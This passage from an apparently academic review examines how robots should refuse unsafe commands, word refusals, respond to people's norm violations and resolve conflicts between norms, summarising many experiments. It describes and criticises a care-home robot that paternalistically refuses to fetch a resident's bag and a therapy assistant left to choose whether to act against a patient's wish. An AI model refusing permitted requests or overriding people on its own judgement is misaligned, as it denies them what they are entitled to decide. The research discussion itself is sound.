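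The main measure is unsafe compliance, the share of risky commands that the robot obeys with harmful results. A policy of always complying scored 70.2%. Three hand-written policies that refuse when the risk looks too high each scored about 25%. One used a fixed threshold, one adjusted the threshold for trust and mood, and one followed a model fitted to human ratings. An agent trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.5%, but it refused 19.2 times per episode, compared with about 10.7 for the hand-written policies, and a smaller share of its refusals was justified.

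Kuzmenko and Shvai then compared four versions of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They tested each version with the personalities it had trained on, and again in a stress test with new personalities and disturbances such as noisier risk estimates.

| Version of PPO | Unsafe compliance, familiar → stress test | Refusals per episode | Trust (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.7% → 9.9% | 14.2 → 27.9 | 0.94 → 0.46 |
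| With memory of earlier steps | 1.9% → 11.4% | 16.6 → 25.5 | 0.97 → 0.56 |
| With unsafe actions blocked ("masked") | 1.3% → 8.3% | 15.6 → 31.2 | 0.99 → 0.58 |
| With a limit on total harm ("Lagrangian") | 1.5% → 8.9% | 16.9 → 30.1 | 0.97 → 0.46 |

According to the abstract, masking eliminates unsafe compliance, but in the results it only reduces it. Unfamiliar people raised unsafe compliance at least fivefold with every version, a much larger effect than the differences between the algorithms. Removing the options to ask and to propose alternatives also worsened results more than any choice of algorithm did. With familiar personalities, that removal raised unsafe compliance from 1.7% to 5.0% and lowered a combined score for refusing when, and only when, it was justified from 0.81 to 0.46.

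That score relies on an odd standard of justification. Whether a refusal counts as justified depends on the command's true risk and on a threshold that moves with the person's state:

*τ* = *τ*₀ + *c*₁(1 − trust) + *c*₂(1 − mood)

The base value *τ*₀ is 0.5. If both weights are 0.2, trust is 0.6 and mood is 0.8, the threshold is 0.5 + 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.62. If refusing is justified when the risk exceeds the threshold, a robot may refuse a command with a risk of 0.6 from a contented, trusting person but not from this one, although the danger is the same. Kuzmenko and Shvai say a higher threshold makes the robot more likely to refuse, but under that reading it makes refusal less likely. Either way, a rule against causing harm shouldn't depend on the speaker's mood, though the tone of a refusal might.

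The human ratings come from 54 people, mostly aged 18 to 24 and living in Ukraine. They read ten short scenarios in which somebody asks a robot to do something clearly risky, such as carry a crate heavier than its rated capacity. Each participant saw a randomly chosen version of each scenario, in which the robot complied, refused with empathy or refused constructively. The seven questions covered appropriateness, safety, trust, empathy, blame if something went wrong, risk, and whether the participant had understood the scenario. Trust averaged 2.84 out of 7 when the robot complied, 6.11 when it refused with empathy and 6.20 when it refused constructively. People judged constructive refusals safest and empathic refusals most empathic.

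These results show that people distrust a robot that obeys dangerous orders. They don't show that a kind or helpful refusal earns more trust than a bare "no", because no participant rated a bare "no". The simulator can't test this either, because its trust formula adds a fixed amount whenever the robot explains a refusal. Every request in the study was dangerous, so nobody rated a robot that refused without good reason.

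### Matching the refusal to the request

People sometimes take a robot's objections seriously. Briggs and colleagues describe experiments in which participants told a robot to knock down towers of soda cans. The robot protested when they chose the red tower, which they had watched it finish building. It would have given in after three repeated requests, but between a third and a half of the participants ended the task before that point. A hidden operator controlled the robot, so the experiments tested people's reactions, not the robot's judgement.

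The wording of a refusal can itself break a norm, such as politeness. Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), in *Tact in Noncompliance*, proposed that a refusal should threaten the listener's self-image in proportion to the seriousness of the request. They showed 58 people videos of a robot teaching two students the game Battleship. When one student left the room, the other asked the robot either to give a hint or to check the absent student's wallet for money. The robot either asked whether the student was sure about the request or rebuked the student by calling the request wrong.

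Participants found the rebuke far too harsh for the hint, and this was the only pairing that clearly made the robot less likeable. There was much weaker evidence that the question was too gentle for the wallet. Jackson and colleagues concluded that a robot should err on the side of gentleness. Wen and Williams (2022), in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality for Robotic Norm Violation*, add that a badly matched response may make communication less effective and damage rapport.

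Later work changed the advice about how to refuse gently. Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024), in *What a Thing to Say!*, had 31 people make four improper requests of a robot while a teammate was out of the room: to hand over the teammate's payment code, falsify the team's time, agree that the teammate was incompetent, and play a harmless prank. The robot's refusals were blunt ("that is absolutely wrong"), formal and apologetic ("on this team, we don't ask such things"), chummy and passive-aggressive, or vague ("What a thing to say"). Mott, Smith and colleagues, in *We Don't Ask Such Things* (2026), repeated the experiment online with 200 people, who each watched four of the exchanges on video.

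| Refusal, ratings out of 7 from the online study | Appropriate | Likely to be effective |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 5.76 | 5.17 |
| Formal and apologetic | 6.14 | 5.13 |
| Chummy | 5.24 | 4.63 |
| Vague | 5.14 | 4.05 |

Both studies support direct refusals over indirect ones. One participant complained that the robot's hints didn't amount to "a yes or no". The researchers recommend what they call bounded proportionality, in which a robot adjusts its harshness but always speaks directly. It should be blunt about moral violations with material consequences, such as the payment code, and formal about social ones, such as the insult.

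The evidence for directness is good, but the evidence for switching between blunt and formal refusals is weaker. In the small study, people rated the formal refusal of the insult much more appropriate than the blunt one (5.68 against 4.45), but rated the two nearly equal for the payment code. The larger study found no clear evidence that the best wording depended on the request, though its participants rated the blunt refusal as closest to what the requests deserved and the formal one as too polite.

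The two direct refusals also invoke different kinds of norm. The blunt one calls the request wrong, while the formal one cites what "we" do "on this team", which suggests that stealing a payment code might be acceptable on another team. The experiments can't show whether people preferred the formal refusal for its apology, its appeal to a shared rule, or both. A robot could apologise and still call the theft wrong, which would be polite without presenting a moral rule as a local custom. Which version does more to uphold the norm is a separate question that depends on how a robot's words affect people's own standards.

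### When the robot is wrong

All this assumes that the robot has judged the command correctly. A robot that refuses on moral grounds may have misread the situation, or it may have the facts right but still have no right to interfere. In the online study, 17 participants worried about a robot enforcing its designers' norms, and about 15 mentioned its creators' values and possible biases.

Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023) unintentionally provide a good example in *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home*. Mohammed, a resident with depression and breathing problems, asks a robot to help him relax by fetching his bag from another room. The bag may contain cigarettes, and the home forbids smoking. The robot offers him chewing gum, and when he insists on the bag, it concludes that he wants to smoke. It finds that this plan conflicts with its standing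 objective of protecting his health, so it refuses and suggests meditation, gum or a talk with a nurse.

Paster and colleagues acknowledge both ways this could go wrong. The bag might contain a phone that Mohammed wants for entertainment, and their robot hasn't considered that a phone might relax him. He might also prefer smoking to protecting his health, and better perception wouldn't help then, because their framework assumes that he and the robot share the same goals.

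One reply to the objection is that the robot should explain itself. Briggs and colleagues point out that a refusal often brings a misunderstanding to light, so a mistaken "no" may take only another sentence or two to correct. But this works only if the robot reveals the belief behind the refusal. If it says "I can't do that" and recommends meditation, Mohammed doesn't know what to correct, whereas if it says it thinks he wants cigarettes, he can answer that he wants his phone. Briggs and colleagues suggest that an unsure robot soften its response or ask before objecting.

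Offering an alternative helps when the robot has understood the goal, and the benchmark suggests that combining alternatives with clarifying questions prevents many bad outcomes. But offering an alternative does little to answer the charge of paternalism. The alternative may not replace what the person wanted, as when a robot offers gum instead of a phone, and a man who has decided to smoke may find a list of wholesome activities more irritating than a plain refusal.

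The strongest reply is to let people overrule the robot, provided that the right person can do it. Mohammed's request involves two norms. If he understands the danger to his lungs, he can choose to accept it, as can the drinker who asks for a beer. The smoking ban is the home's rule, so its staff can relax it and he can't. But the bag is his and fetching it breaks neither norm, so the robot could bring it and remind him of the ban. If he wanted to smoke beside a neighbour on oxygen, neither his consent nor the staff's permission would justify bringing him a lighter.

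## How should a robot respond when people break norms, and can its response change the norms?

A robot can avoid doing wrong by refusing an order, but people also break norms without asking a robot for anything. Suppose that at the dinner the robot waiter is serving, one guest eats the fish with a salad fork and another mocks a third guest's stammer. The waiter took no part in either, but the guests can all see how it responds. It has five main options, and the guests may draw a different conclusion from each.

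| Response | What the waiter might do about the mockery | What onlookers may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Go on pouring the wine | Such remarks are acceptable here, or the robot missed it |
| Ask | "Did you mean to say that?" | The remark is open to question |
| Remind | "Please let him finish" | There is a rule, and the speaker forgot it |
| Rebuke | "That was cruel" | The remark was wrong, and the robot thinks it may say so |
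| Report | Tell the host later | The matter is serious, and the robot is keeping watch on everyone |

Mott and Williams (2023) asked people to interpret stories about robots that witness or face norm violations. Respondents valued a proportionate response because it gives the violator a chance to reflect and improve. Reporting violations makes people more uneasy. In Mott and colleagues' online study of refusals, about 20 of the 200 participants raised concerns about what data the robot collected and who would receive it. Some wanted to know whether the robot would tell a supervisor or the teammate who had left the room.

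### A question that sounds like consent

The best-known evidence that a robot can shift people's moral judgements concerns clarification questions, which are not meant to have any moral content. When a command is ambiguous, dialogue software typically asks for clarification before any other part of the program checks whether the command is acceptable. Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, give the example of a person who tells a robot to punch Sean. The robot asks which Sean, which suggests that it would punch one of them, even though its moral reasoning might rule out punching anybody. If it then refuses to punch Sean Bailey, the refusal doesn't rule out punching Sean McColl.

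Jackson and Williams tested the effect online with 58 adults in the United States. Participants first watched a video in which Pepper, a humanoid robot, tells a person that a colleague's experiment has been running all night on one of two computers. They then rated, from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7, whether it would be morally permissible for the robot to knock over one of the computers, and whether the robot would think so. Next, half of them saw the person tell Pepper to knock over "the computer" and Pepper ask whether to knock over the left one or the right one. The other half saw the same exchange with "inspect" in place of "knock over". Both groups then answered the same two questions about knocking over a computer a second time.

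At the start, participants clearly thought it wrong, with an average rating between 1.8 and 2.6. After the second video, permissibility ratings rose more in the "knock over" group than in the "inspect" group, by about one standard deviation (95% credible interval 0.49 to 1.60), which psychologists count as a large effect. Beliefs about the robot's own view shifted by almost the same amount. The data were about 310 times more likely if the two groups' own judgements shifted by different amounts than if they shifted by the same amount.

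An earlier experiment by Jackson and Williams (2018), in *Robot*, found the same pattern with 60 people who only read the exchange and imagined giving the order. Those who watched somebody else give it shifted about as much, so bystanders may be as susceptible as the person talking to the robot.

The design has a serious flaw, which Jackson and Williams acknowledge. The two groups heard different requests as well as different questions, so the shift may have been caused by the person and not the robot. A colleague who wants a computer knocked over presumably has some reason. The ratings also don't show what participants inferred. Participants may have decided that the computers must be worthless, which would leave their norm against wrecking valuable equipment intact. Or they may have taken the robot's apparent willingness as a sign of what people in that laboratory accept, which would mean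 they were treating the rule as a social norm in Bicchieri's sense. They gave their ratings straight after a ten-second video, so the study doesn't show how long the effect lasts or whether anyone would act on it.

### Check every reading, then ask

Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, trace the problem to people's assumption, described by the philosopher Paul Grice, that a cooperative speaker asks only for information that matters. A robot that will refuse either way doesn't need to know which Sean is meant, so if it asks, a listener concludes that it is willing to comply.

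Their remedy changes the order of the steps. Given an ambiguous command, the robot now does the following:

1. It lists the possible readings of the command.
2. It simulates carrying out each one in a temporary copy of its model of the world, and notes any forbidden action, forbidden outcome or practical obstacle.
3. If several readings survive, it asks the person to choose among those only.
4. If one survives, it announces that it assumes the person meant this one, and starts on it.
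5. If none survives, it explains why it can't carry out any of them.

If a person tells the robot to fetch "the vase" when one vase is plastic and the other is too fragile for it to handle, the robot says it assumes the person means the plastic one and goes to get it. If the person tells it to destroy "the notebook", it says it can't destroy the green one or the red one because destroying things is forbidden. The method gets unwieldy with a command such as "take the thing to the place", which could have hundreds of readings. The robot can also pick the wrong vase if the person meant a third one that it can't see.

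In the test, 80 people watched a video of an office worker who arrives first, decides he deserves a bonus and tells Pepper to steal the cash box. In one version, Pepper asks whether he means the green box or the red one. In the other, it says it can steal neither because stealing is forbidden. People who saw the refusal judged the theft less permissible and thought better of the robot's principles. The evidence for the first effect was strong (a Bayes factor of 18.7), but the evidence for the second was far stronger (over 12,000). They also considered the refusing robot more intelligent and its answer more appropriate.

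This experiment closes the main gap in the 2019 study, because both groups heard the same request and only the robot's reply differed. But the experiment lacked a group in which the robot stayed silent, so the refusal may have strengthened the norm or the question may have weakened it. Jackson and Williams claim only that their method reinforced the norm or at least avoided weakening it.

An earlier result favours the second possibility. In the Battleship experiment by Jackson and colleagues, neither the rebuke nor the pointed question changed how permissible people judged the act. Both replies expressed disapproval, though one was harsher. A question seems to weaken the norm when it takes the wrongful act for granted. A robot can therefore ask questions about a wrongful act, provided it asks whether to do it rather than how.

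An excuse can mislead people in a similar way. If a robot says only that its arms are too weak to throw hot coffee at someone, it implies that a stronger robot might do it. In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (2025), Hanson, Briggs and colleagues varied both the norm violation and the practical difficulty. A person told a Nao robot to push, drop or throw an empty cup, a cup of water or a cup of hot coffee at a woman named Gabbie, and participants chose the reply they preferred. Hanson and colleagues conclude that a robot should consistently mention the norm when it refuses, even if it also has a practical reason. Whether it should also mention the practical reason depends on the case.

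In 2019 Jackson and Williams did not know whether a voice assistant without a body, such as Siri, would have the same influence. Their text-only experiment suggests that people don't need to see a body, although its participants were still imagining a robot. A chatbot that asks which colleague a defamatory email should name could plausibly have the same effect. None of these experiments tests a chatbot that approves of something its user has already done, which is different because the approval is explicit and there may be no bystander.

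### Answering sexist abuse

A 2019 UNESCO report criticised voice assistants with female voices for tolerating insults and sexual harassment, and warned that they could teach people to expect the same of women. Winkle, Melsión and colleagues (2021) tested other responses to abuse with 311 Swedish pupils aged 10 to 15 in *Boosting Robot Credibility and Challenging Gender Norms in Responding to Abusive Behaviour*.

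The pupils watched a robot head with a female voice and face tell two young people about studying robotics. It said that it would especially like to work with girls, because the future was "too important to be left to men". A male actor then insulted it. In the version for older pupils he swore at it and said that girls belonged in the kitchen. The robot gave one of three replies:

- It declined to engage ("I won't respond to that"), which was one of Siri's real replies to abuse at the time.
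- It argued that teams with both men and women make better robots.
- It hit back, calling him an idiot it wouldn't want to work with anyway.

Girls found the robot more credible when it answered an insult with an argument or a retort, and boys found it no less credible. The reasoned reply may also have reduced boys' bias about girls and computing. Pupils in each age group all heard the same insult, so the robot's reply probably caused any difference. But the reasoned reply argued for including women. That argument may have changed boys' minds, and if so, an objection without it would have had less effect.

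In *Norm-Breaking Responses to Sexist Abuse*, Winkle, Jackson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 225 adults in the United States, Sweden and Japan. Answering back raised the robot's credibility in all three countries, regardless of participants' gender or earlier biases. However, a robot may gain credibility without changing the norm. Neither study included a robot that ignored the abuse, so the common worry that silence condones abuse is plausible but untested here.

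The robot in these videos defended one norm by breaking another, the expectation that women should be polite and accommodating. A designer who chose replies by how much people liked them might never allow this. The cross-cultural paper cites work in Korea by Chin and colleagues, who found that empathetic replies might make abusers feel the most guilt. But nearly all of those replies were apologies, and UNESCO objected to female-sounding machines that apologise for being insulted, so the reply most likely to make an abuser feel guilty may be a bad one for bystanders to hear.

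### Does a robot have the standing to criticise?

Standing is the entitlement to criticise someone. A person can lack it even when the criticism is true, as a thief does when lecturing others about theft. Whether a robot has standing depends partly on whether people hold robots to the norms they hold each other to.

Malle and colleagues compared how people blame robots and humans in versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway train will kill several people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (Starr, Malle and Williams, 2021) summarises the results. In the first experiment, people blamed a human repairman more than a robot for diverting the train, and a robot more than a human for failing to divert it. The extra blame for a robot's inaction appeared again in later studies, including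 one in Japan. In a version with pictures, only a mechanical-looking robot received more blame for doing nothing than for acting, while people treated humanlike robots and bodiless AI systems much as they treated humans.

When researchers asked what the repairman or the robot *should* do, people gave similar answers for both: divert the train. They judged the two differently only when assigning blame. Starr and colleagues suggest that people understand why a human can't bring himself to kill one person to save others, and partly excuse him, but make no such allowance for a machine. If so, people apply the same norm to both but forgive robots less for breaking it.

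In their own experiment, the robot gave advice instead of acting. Participants read about a repairman in a coal mine who could save four miners by diverting a train towards a fifth, and who asked his assistant for an opinion. The assistant was either a human or a robot, and advised either for or against diverting the train.

| Average blame for the adviser (0 to 10) | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
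| Advised diverting the train | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| Advised leaving it alone | 3.4 | 5.3 |

Robots received more blame overall, but the data were inconclusive about whether the kind of advice affected blame. People trusted both kinds of adviser more when they recommended saving the four. However, a repairman who follows that advice may be blamed more than if he had done nothing. Starr and colleagues warn that the most popular advice isn't necessarily the most ethical.

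Of the 370 people who read about a robot adviser, 38.9% rejected the idea of blaming a robot at all, and Starr and colleagues excluded them from the analysis. This may be the most telling figure on whether a robot has the standing to rebuke people, since many would presumably resent being called to account by something they can't call to account in return. People also trusted the robot less than the human on moral matters (3.7 against 4.5 out of 7), though not on competence. In Mott and colleagues' study, 16 participants were apprehensive about organisations that might give a robot power over human workers.

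A robot's good example may not influence people the way a person's does, either. The cross-cultural paper describes a Japanese experiment by Maeda and colleagues in which people felt less inclined to litter after watching a person pick up litter, but watching a robot do it made them feel less guilty about littering. Perhaps they thought the person was following a norm while the robot was just providing a service.

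A robot need not keep quiet when people break norms, since the pupils who watched one answer abuse did not hold it against the robot. But the evidence above suggests limiting what the robot claims. It can say "He hadn't finished speaking" based only on what it heard, while "You should be ashamed of yourself" assumes a moral authority that many people don't grant to machines.

### The fork and the stammer

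The seriousness of a violation may not be enough to determine how a robot should respond. In a study by Mott and colleagues, participants judged two of the requests made to a robot equally wrong: falsifying the team's time (5.18 out of 7) and agreeing that an absent teammate was incompetent (5.16). They also rated whether the harshness of the robot's reply fitted the request, where 4 meant a good fit and lower numbers meant too polite. Replies averaged 3.61 for the cheating and 3.08 for the insult, so people seem to have wanted a harsher answer to the insult. Mott and colleagues did not design the study for this comparison, and other differences between the scenes could also explain the gap.

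Mott and colleagues recommend a formal reply to the insult because they classify it as a breach of "social etiquette". By Turiel's criteria, it is closer to a moral violation, because it has a victim and would be unkind even if someone permitted it. A robot that followed their classification would therefore respond to cruelty in a tone suited to a breach of etiquette.

The nearest evidence on the wrong fork comes from studies of small wrongs. The Battleship robot became less likeable when it rebuked the request for a hint, and participants in the study by Mott and colleagues found replies to the prank less natural than replies to the payment-code request. The guest with the salad fork has hurt no one, and a public correction would embarrass them more than the fork does. They may also come from a place where people use whichever fork is nearest. The waiter can say nothing, or quietly bring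 a fish fork and explain if the guest asks. An onlooker might conclude that forks don't matter much at this table, but that would do little harm and may be true.

If the robot waiter ignores the mockery, the guest who stammers may conclude that everyone accepts it. A short, direct remark would be better, even if the host is amused. The waiter still needs local knowledge, because old friends may tease each other in ways that sound cruel to a stranger. If it is unsure, it can check with the person being teased.

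This advice goes beyond the evidence. None of the experiments described here includes a breach as trivial as using the wrong fork, or compares a convention with a moral rule of equal seriousness. Researchers could test the advice directly by having a robot make the same remark about both kinds of breach, and stay silent in a third condition. They could then ask people what they thought of the robot, and whether the act would still be wrong if the host allowed it.

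## How can a machine resolve a conflict between norms of different kinds?

A robot waiter that interrupts a toast to warn a guest about peanut sauce breaks a social norm to follow a moral rule. Most people would do the same without much thought, but a machine needs a procedure that also gives sensible answers when the danger is doubtful or when one warning would require many interruptions. Standard deontic logic can't provide one. If the robot must keep silent and must also speak, the logic's usual principles imply that everything is obligatory, a result called normative explosion.

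### A price for every violation

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, avoid the explosion by letting a robot temporarily suspend a norm, with a penalty for doing so. They write norms in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("at every time step from now on") and U ("until") to ordinary logic. They model the robot's surroundings as a Markov decision process: a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. Their model uses only the norms and their weights, without the usual reward.

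Their test case is a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot that works in two rooms with a person wandering between them. It has four norms:

| Norm | Formula (simplified) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Duty: keep all rooms clean | G clean | 1 |
| Social norm: don't talk to people while they are speaking | G (¬talk U ¬speaking) | 5 |
| Safety norm: don't get damaged | G ¬damaged | 200 |
| Moral norm: don't injure people or let them be injured | G ¬injured | 40,000 |

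Software turns each formula into a small state machine that tracks compliance. At every time step the robot chooses a physical action and also chooses, for each norm, whether to keep or suspend it. If it suspends a norm, that norm's state machine stays where it was, as if the step had not happened, and the robot pays the norm's weight. The total cost of a course of action is

Viol = Σₜ γᵗ × (weights of the norms suspended at step *t*)

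The discount factor γ, set at 0.99, makes each violation count slightly less than the same violation one step earlier. The planner searches for the behaviour with the lowest expected total.

In one scenario, the robot finds a puddle that would damage it. Waiting three steps for the puddle to evaporate carries a penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.98, or about 2.97, while damage carries a penalty of 200, so the robot waits. In another, it finds broken glass that would damage it and injure the person. The person changes rooms with a probability of 0.125 per step, so ignoring the glass for one step carries a penalty of at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001. The robot therefore vacuums up the glass, even though this damages it.

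In the last scenario, the robot can warn the person, who may be on the phone. The expected penalty for interrupting the call is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96, because the call has a 0.8 chance of still going on when the robot arrives. After the warning, the robot can leave the glass where it is forever, which adds a penalty of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The total of 103.96 is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call and leaves the glass.

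That is a reasonable result, but it had little to do with the conflict between good manners and safety, since the interruption accounts for less than 4 of the 104 points. The close choice was between leaving the floor permanently dirty and damaging the robot, and it depended on the discount factor. With a factor of 0.995, the dirty floor would count for 200 points and the robot would vacuum up the glass instead. Discounting affects the moral norm too. With a factor of 0.99, an injury 900 steps away counts for less than one interruption now. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that it is debatable whether future wrongs should count for less.

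Planning time also grows exponentially with the number of norms, so the method quickly becomes impractical. The robot needs all the probabilities, and somebody has to set the weights in advance. Malle and colleagues cite this planner as a way to act on graded normative demand, so the weights could come from how strongly a community demands that each norm be followed.

### The waiter's arithmetic

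Suppose a robot assigns a penalty of 2 to interrupting a toast and 50 to a guest having a severe allergic reaction to the food. If *p* is the chance of a reaction without a warning, and a warning always prevents it, then the expected penalty is 50*p* for staying silent and 2 for speaking. The robot interrupts when 50*p* is greater than 2, or when *p* is above 0.04, so at a 3% chance of a reaction it lets the speaker finish.

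With the same weights, 25 interruptions are as bad as one harm, and 26 are worse. Suppose a restaurant has 26 private dining rooms with a toast under way in each. The kitchen staff discover that they have sent peanut sauce to an allergic guest, but they don't know which room the guest is in. The robot could warn every room over the loudspeakers, but it keeps quiet because the interruptions have a total weight of 52 and the harm weighs only 50. The guest is then certain to be harmed. The robot wouldn't warn just a few of the rooms either, because the chance of harm in each is 1 in 26, or 0.038, which is below the threshold.

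A defender of weights could answer that the robot is only being consistent. Anyone who would let a 3.8% risk pass in each of 26 separate restaurants has already accepted about one harm, on average, to avoid interrupting 26 toasts. This is a fair challenge to people's intuitions about small risks. But if the result still seems wrong, a designer who changes the weights can't make the robot less willing to trade a guest's safety for good manners without also making it interrupt over more remote risks. With a weight of 50,000 for the harm, the robot would interrupt up to 24,999 toasts to save one guest, but it would also interrupt a toast over a risk of 1 in 20,000. The same ratio of weights determines both the risk threshold (originally 2/50) and the exchange rate between toasts and harms (originally 50/2).

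Strict priority removes the exchange rate. The robot first finds the plans with the lowest chance of breaking the moral rule, and considers the toast only if several plans tie. This is called a lexicographic ordering, because words in a dictionary are sorted by their second letter only when their first letters match. Kasenberg and Scheutz left it for future work, but researchers use such orderings, often to put compliance with norms ahead of an agent's reward. Alcaraz (2026) tests strict lexicographic selection and a variant of it in simulated taxi environments in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*.

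With strict priority, the robot warns all 26 rooms, and it would warn 26,000. However, any chance of harm above zero then justifies an interruption, and in a real kitchen the chance is never zero. A supplier may have mislabelled a jar, or a guest may have an undiscovered allergy. The robot would therefore interrupt every toast, and the norm of silence would have no influence on it.

An obvious fix is to add a tolerance, so that the robot treats two risks as equal if they differ by less than, say, 0.001. It would then leave most toasts alone. But the tolerance applies to each decision separately, so a robot that accepted a risk of 0.0009 at each of 1,000 dinners would have a 59% chance of letting at least one guest come to harm.

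### Reasons that defeat other reasons

Weights and strict priority both compare quantities, and neither records why one norm should give way to another. GRACE, short for "Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt", is an architecture that does. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, object to AI agents that fold norms and goals into one policy, because nobody can then inspect or correct the normative part separately. They divide each decision among three modules:

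- The Moral Module works out which types of action are permissible, such as "report a risk of harm".
- The Decision-Making Module, which can be almost any AI agent, chooses the specific action that best serves the task within those types.
- The Guard checks the chosen action and blocks it if it doesn't belong to a permitted type.

A Moral Advisor, who may be a single overseer or a committee, corrects the system after mistakes. Under this division, how well an action serves the task does not affect whether it is permissible. Developers can also install a more capable agent without rewriting the norms.

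The Moral Module reasons with defaults, a format it takes from the philosopher John Horty. A default links a fact to a type of action that the fact counts in favour of, and a priority ordering settles which default wins when two conflict. Such reasoning is defeasible, meaning that a stronger reason can defeat a weaker one without deleting it. The waiter might have two defaults:

- toast in progress → keep silent
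- guest about to eat an allergen → warn the guest

If the second default has priority, 26 toasts can't outweigh one guest, because priorities aren't summed. The robot also doesn't have to interrupt because a jar might be mislabelled, since a remote possibility need not trigger that default. But somebody has to decide how likely the danger must be before "about to eat an allergen" counts as a fact. The weighted method calculated that threshold from its weights. In GRACE, it has to be set as part of the definition of a fact, where people can at least see it and argue about it.

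Jahn and colleagues illustrate the system with an imaginary therapy assistant. The assistant starts with a default to protect private data and a stronger one to follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The patient's location is private, so the Moral Module permits only actions that protect it, and the assistant does nothing. The Moral Advisor objects that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable harm. The module then adds a default for reporting such harm and ranks it above the privacy default, which was the only one that applied in this case.

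In the next case, a patient sends the same message but asks the assistant not to intervene. Reporting the danger conflicts with following the patient's wish, and the system doesn't rank one above the other. The Moral Module classifies both actions as permissible and leaves the choice to the Decision-Making Module.

The separation therefore breaks down in the case where it matters most, because a module built to perform the task well is now settling a moral conflict. Jahn and colleagues point out that this module can estimate how serious the danger is and whether help would arrive in time. But it could also choose whatever best serves its instrumental goal, which may be a poor guide to whether to call for help. Conflicts between unranked reasons will keep appearing, because each correction ranks a new reason only above the reasons that applied in the case the advisor criticised. The system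 could consult the advisor whenever it finds such a conflict, but a patient in danger may not be able to wait. Proof-of-concept versions exist for reinforcement learning and for language models, but Jahn and colleagues have yet to evaluate the full system, including how well it takes advice from real overseers.

### When people accept a broken rule

An advisor needs some basis for ranking reasons, and psychologists have studied how people rank them. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) analysed answers from 301 people about 25 cases of cutting in line at a deli, an airport or a bathroom. Agreement varied by degrees from case to case, and no simple rule explained it. The rule "you may cut in if you don't want the main service" would excuse a diner who needs a clean spoon, but it doesn't predict the overall pattern.

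Participants also rated how much better or worse off the line-cutter and the people waiting would be, and what would happen if everyone in the same situation cut in. Their answers to this last question correlated most strongly with their verdicts. Psychologists use the term universalisation for judging an act by what would happen if everyone in the same situation did it. The correlation doesn't prove that people reached their verdicts this way, since someone who already disapproved of an act might also expect worse consequences from it.

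*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) brings together cases about three rules. The first rule is against cutting in line, and the second protects other people's property. The researchers invented the third, which forbids "cannonballing" into a summer camp's pool, so participants couldn't know its exceptions from experience. Each of the cases below received 60 or 86 answers.

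| Rule | Reason for breaking it | Share who accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No cutting in line | The person's flight leaves in three hours | 5% |
| No cutting in line | A diabetic customer urgently needs sugar | 88% |
| Leave other people's property alone | A stranger offers a man $100 to break all his neighbour's windows | 3% |
| Leave other people's property alone | A stranger will kill a man's son unless he paints over a mural by the neighbour's daughter | 87% |
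| No cannonballing, because splashes would ruin the art nearby | The child is so small that she makes no loud noise, but she still makes a big splash | 32% |
| No cannonballing, because noise would distract children in the art tent | A bee is attacking the child | 70% |

People made exceptions to all three rules, including the property rule, which would usually count as moral by Turiel's criteria because breaking it has a victim. This is evidence against strict priority as a description of how people think. Most participants accepted breaking the property rule in 11 of 54 cases, the queue rule in 33 of 66 and the pool rule in 14 of 28. These proportions depend on which cases the researchers chose, so they don't show that the property rule is firmer than the others. The participants all lived in the United States. Such results also describe what people think is right, which may differ from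 what is right, as Awad and colleagues stress of their own study.

The purpose of a rule mattered, as the example of the quiet child shows, and so did the likely consent of the person it protects. Jin and colleagues note that many people would allow someone to accept a million dollars to paint a neighbour's mailbox blue without asking the neighbour, especially if the neighbour got a large share. *When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) explains such judgements by "virtual bargaining", in which people imagine what everyone affected would agree to if they could negotiate.

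Universalisation is easier to turn into a program. In *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, Kwon, Tan and colleagues (2023) showed people simulated agents queueing for water, some of whom left the queue to reach it sooner. They computed what would happen if every agent headed straight for the water. This result, together with the actual benefits and harms, helped explain people's judgements.

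Asking the same question helps the waiter decide when to interrupt. If every waiter interrupted whenever there was any chance of an allergen, few speakers would finish a toast. Hardly any toasts would suffer if waiters interrupted only on seeing an allergic guest lift a spoonful of peanut sauce. Universalisation therefore counts against the policy that follows from strict priority, for a reason the guests would understand. It doesn't give an exact threshold for interrupting, but it shows that the threshold is meant to protect guests from likely harm while letting most toasts go on.

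### Rules as stored agreements

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, treat exceptions as part of what a rule is. Contractualism holds that the right arrangement is the one everyone affected would agree to under fair conditions. Working that out for each decision would take too long, so people store the results of past agreements as rules. They argue that a machine should do the same, following the stored rule in ordinary cases and working out the agreement afresh when a case is unusual and the stakes are high enough. For example, a town bans noise after 10 p.m. to protect people who want to sleep. If all the neighbours have agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve, the ban protects no one that night.

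In their formal version, the best arrangement *x* maximises the Nash product, which multiplies together each person's gain compared with having no agreement:

∏ᵢ Δuᵢ(*x*)

Two people who gain 4 each score 16, but gains of 9 and 1 score only 9, although they add up to more. The product thus favours arrangements that benefit everyone. A machine with limited resources also has to choose a method *m* for finding an arrangement *x*ₘ. It can apply a rule, universalise, simulate a negotiation or consult the people themselves. It should pick the method with the highest expected value of

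∏ᵢ Δuᵢ(*x*ₘ) − C(*m*, *x*ₘ)

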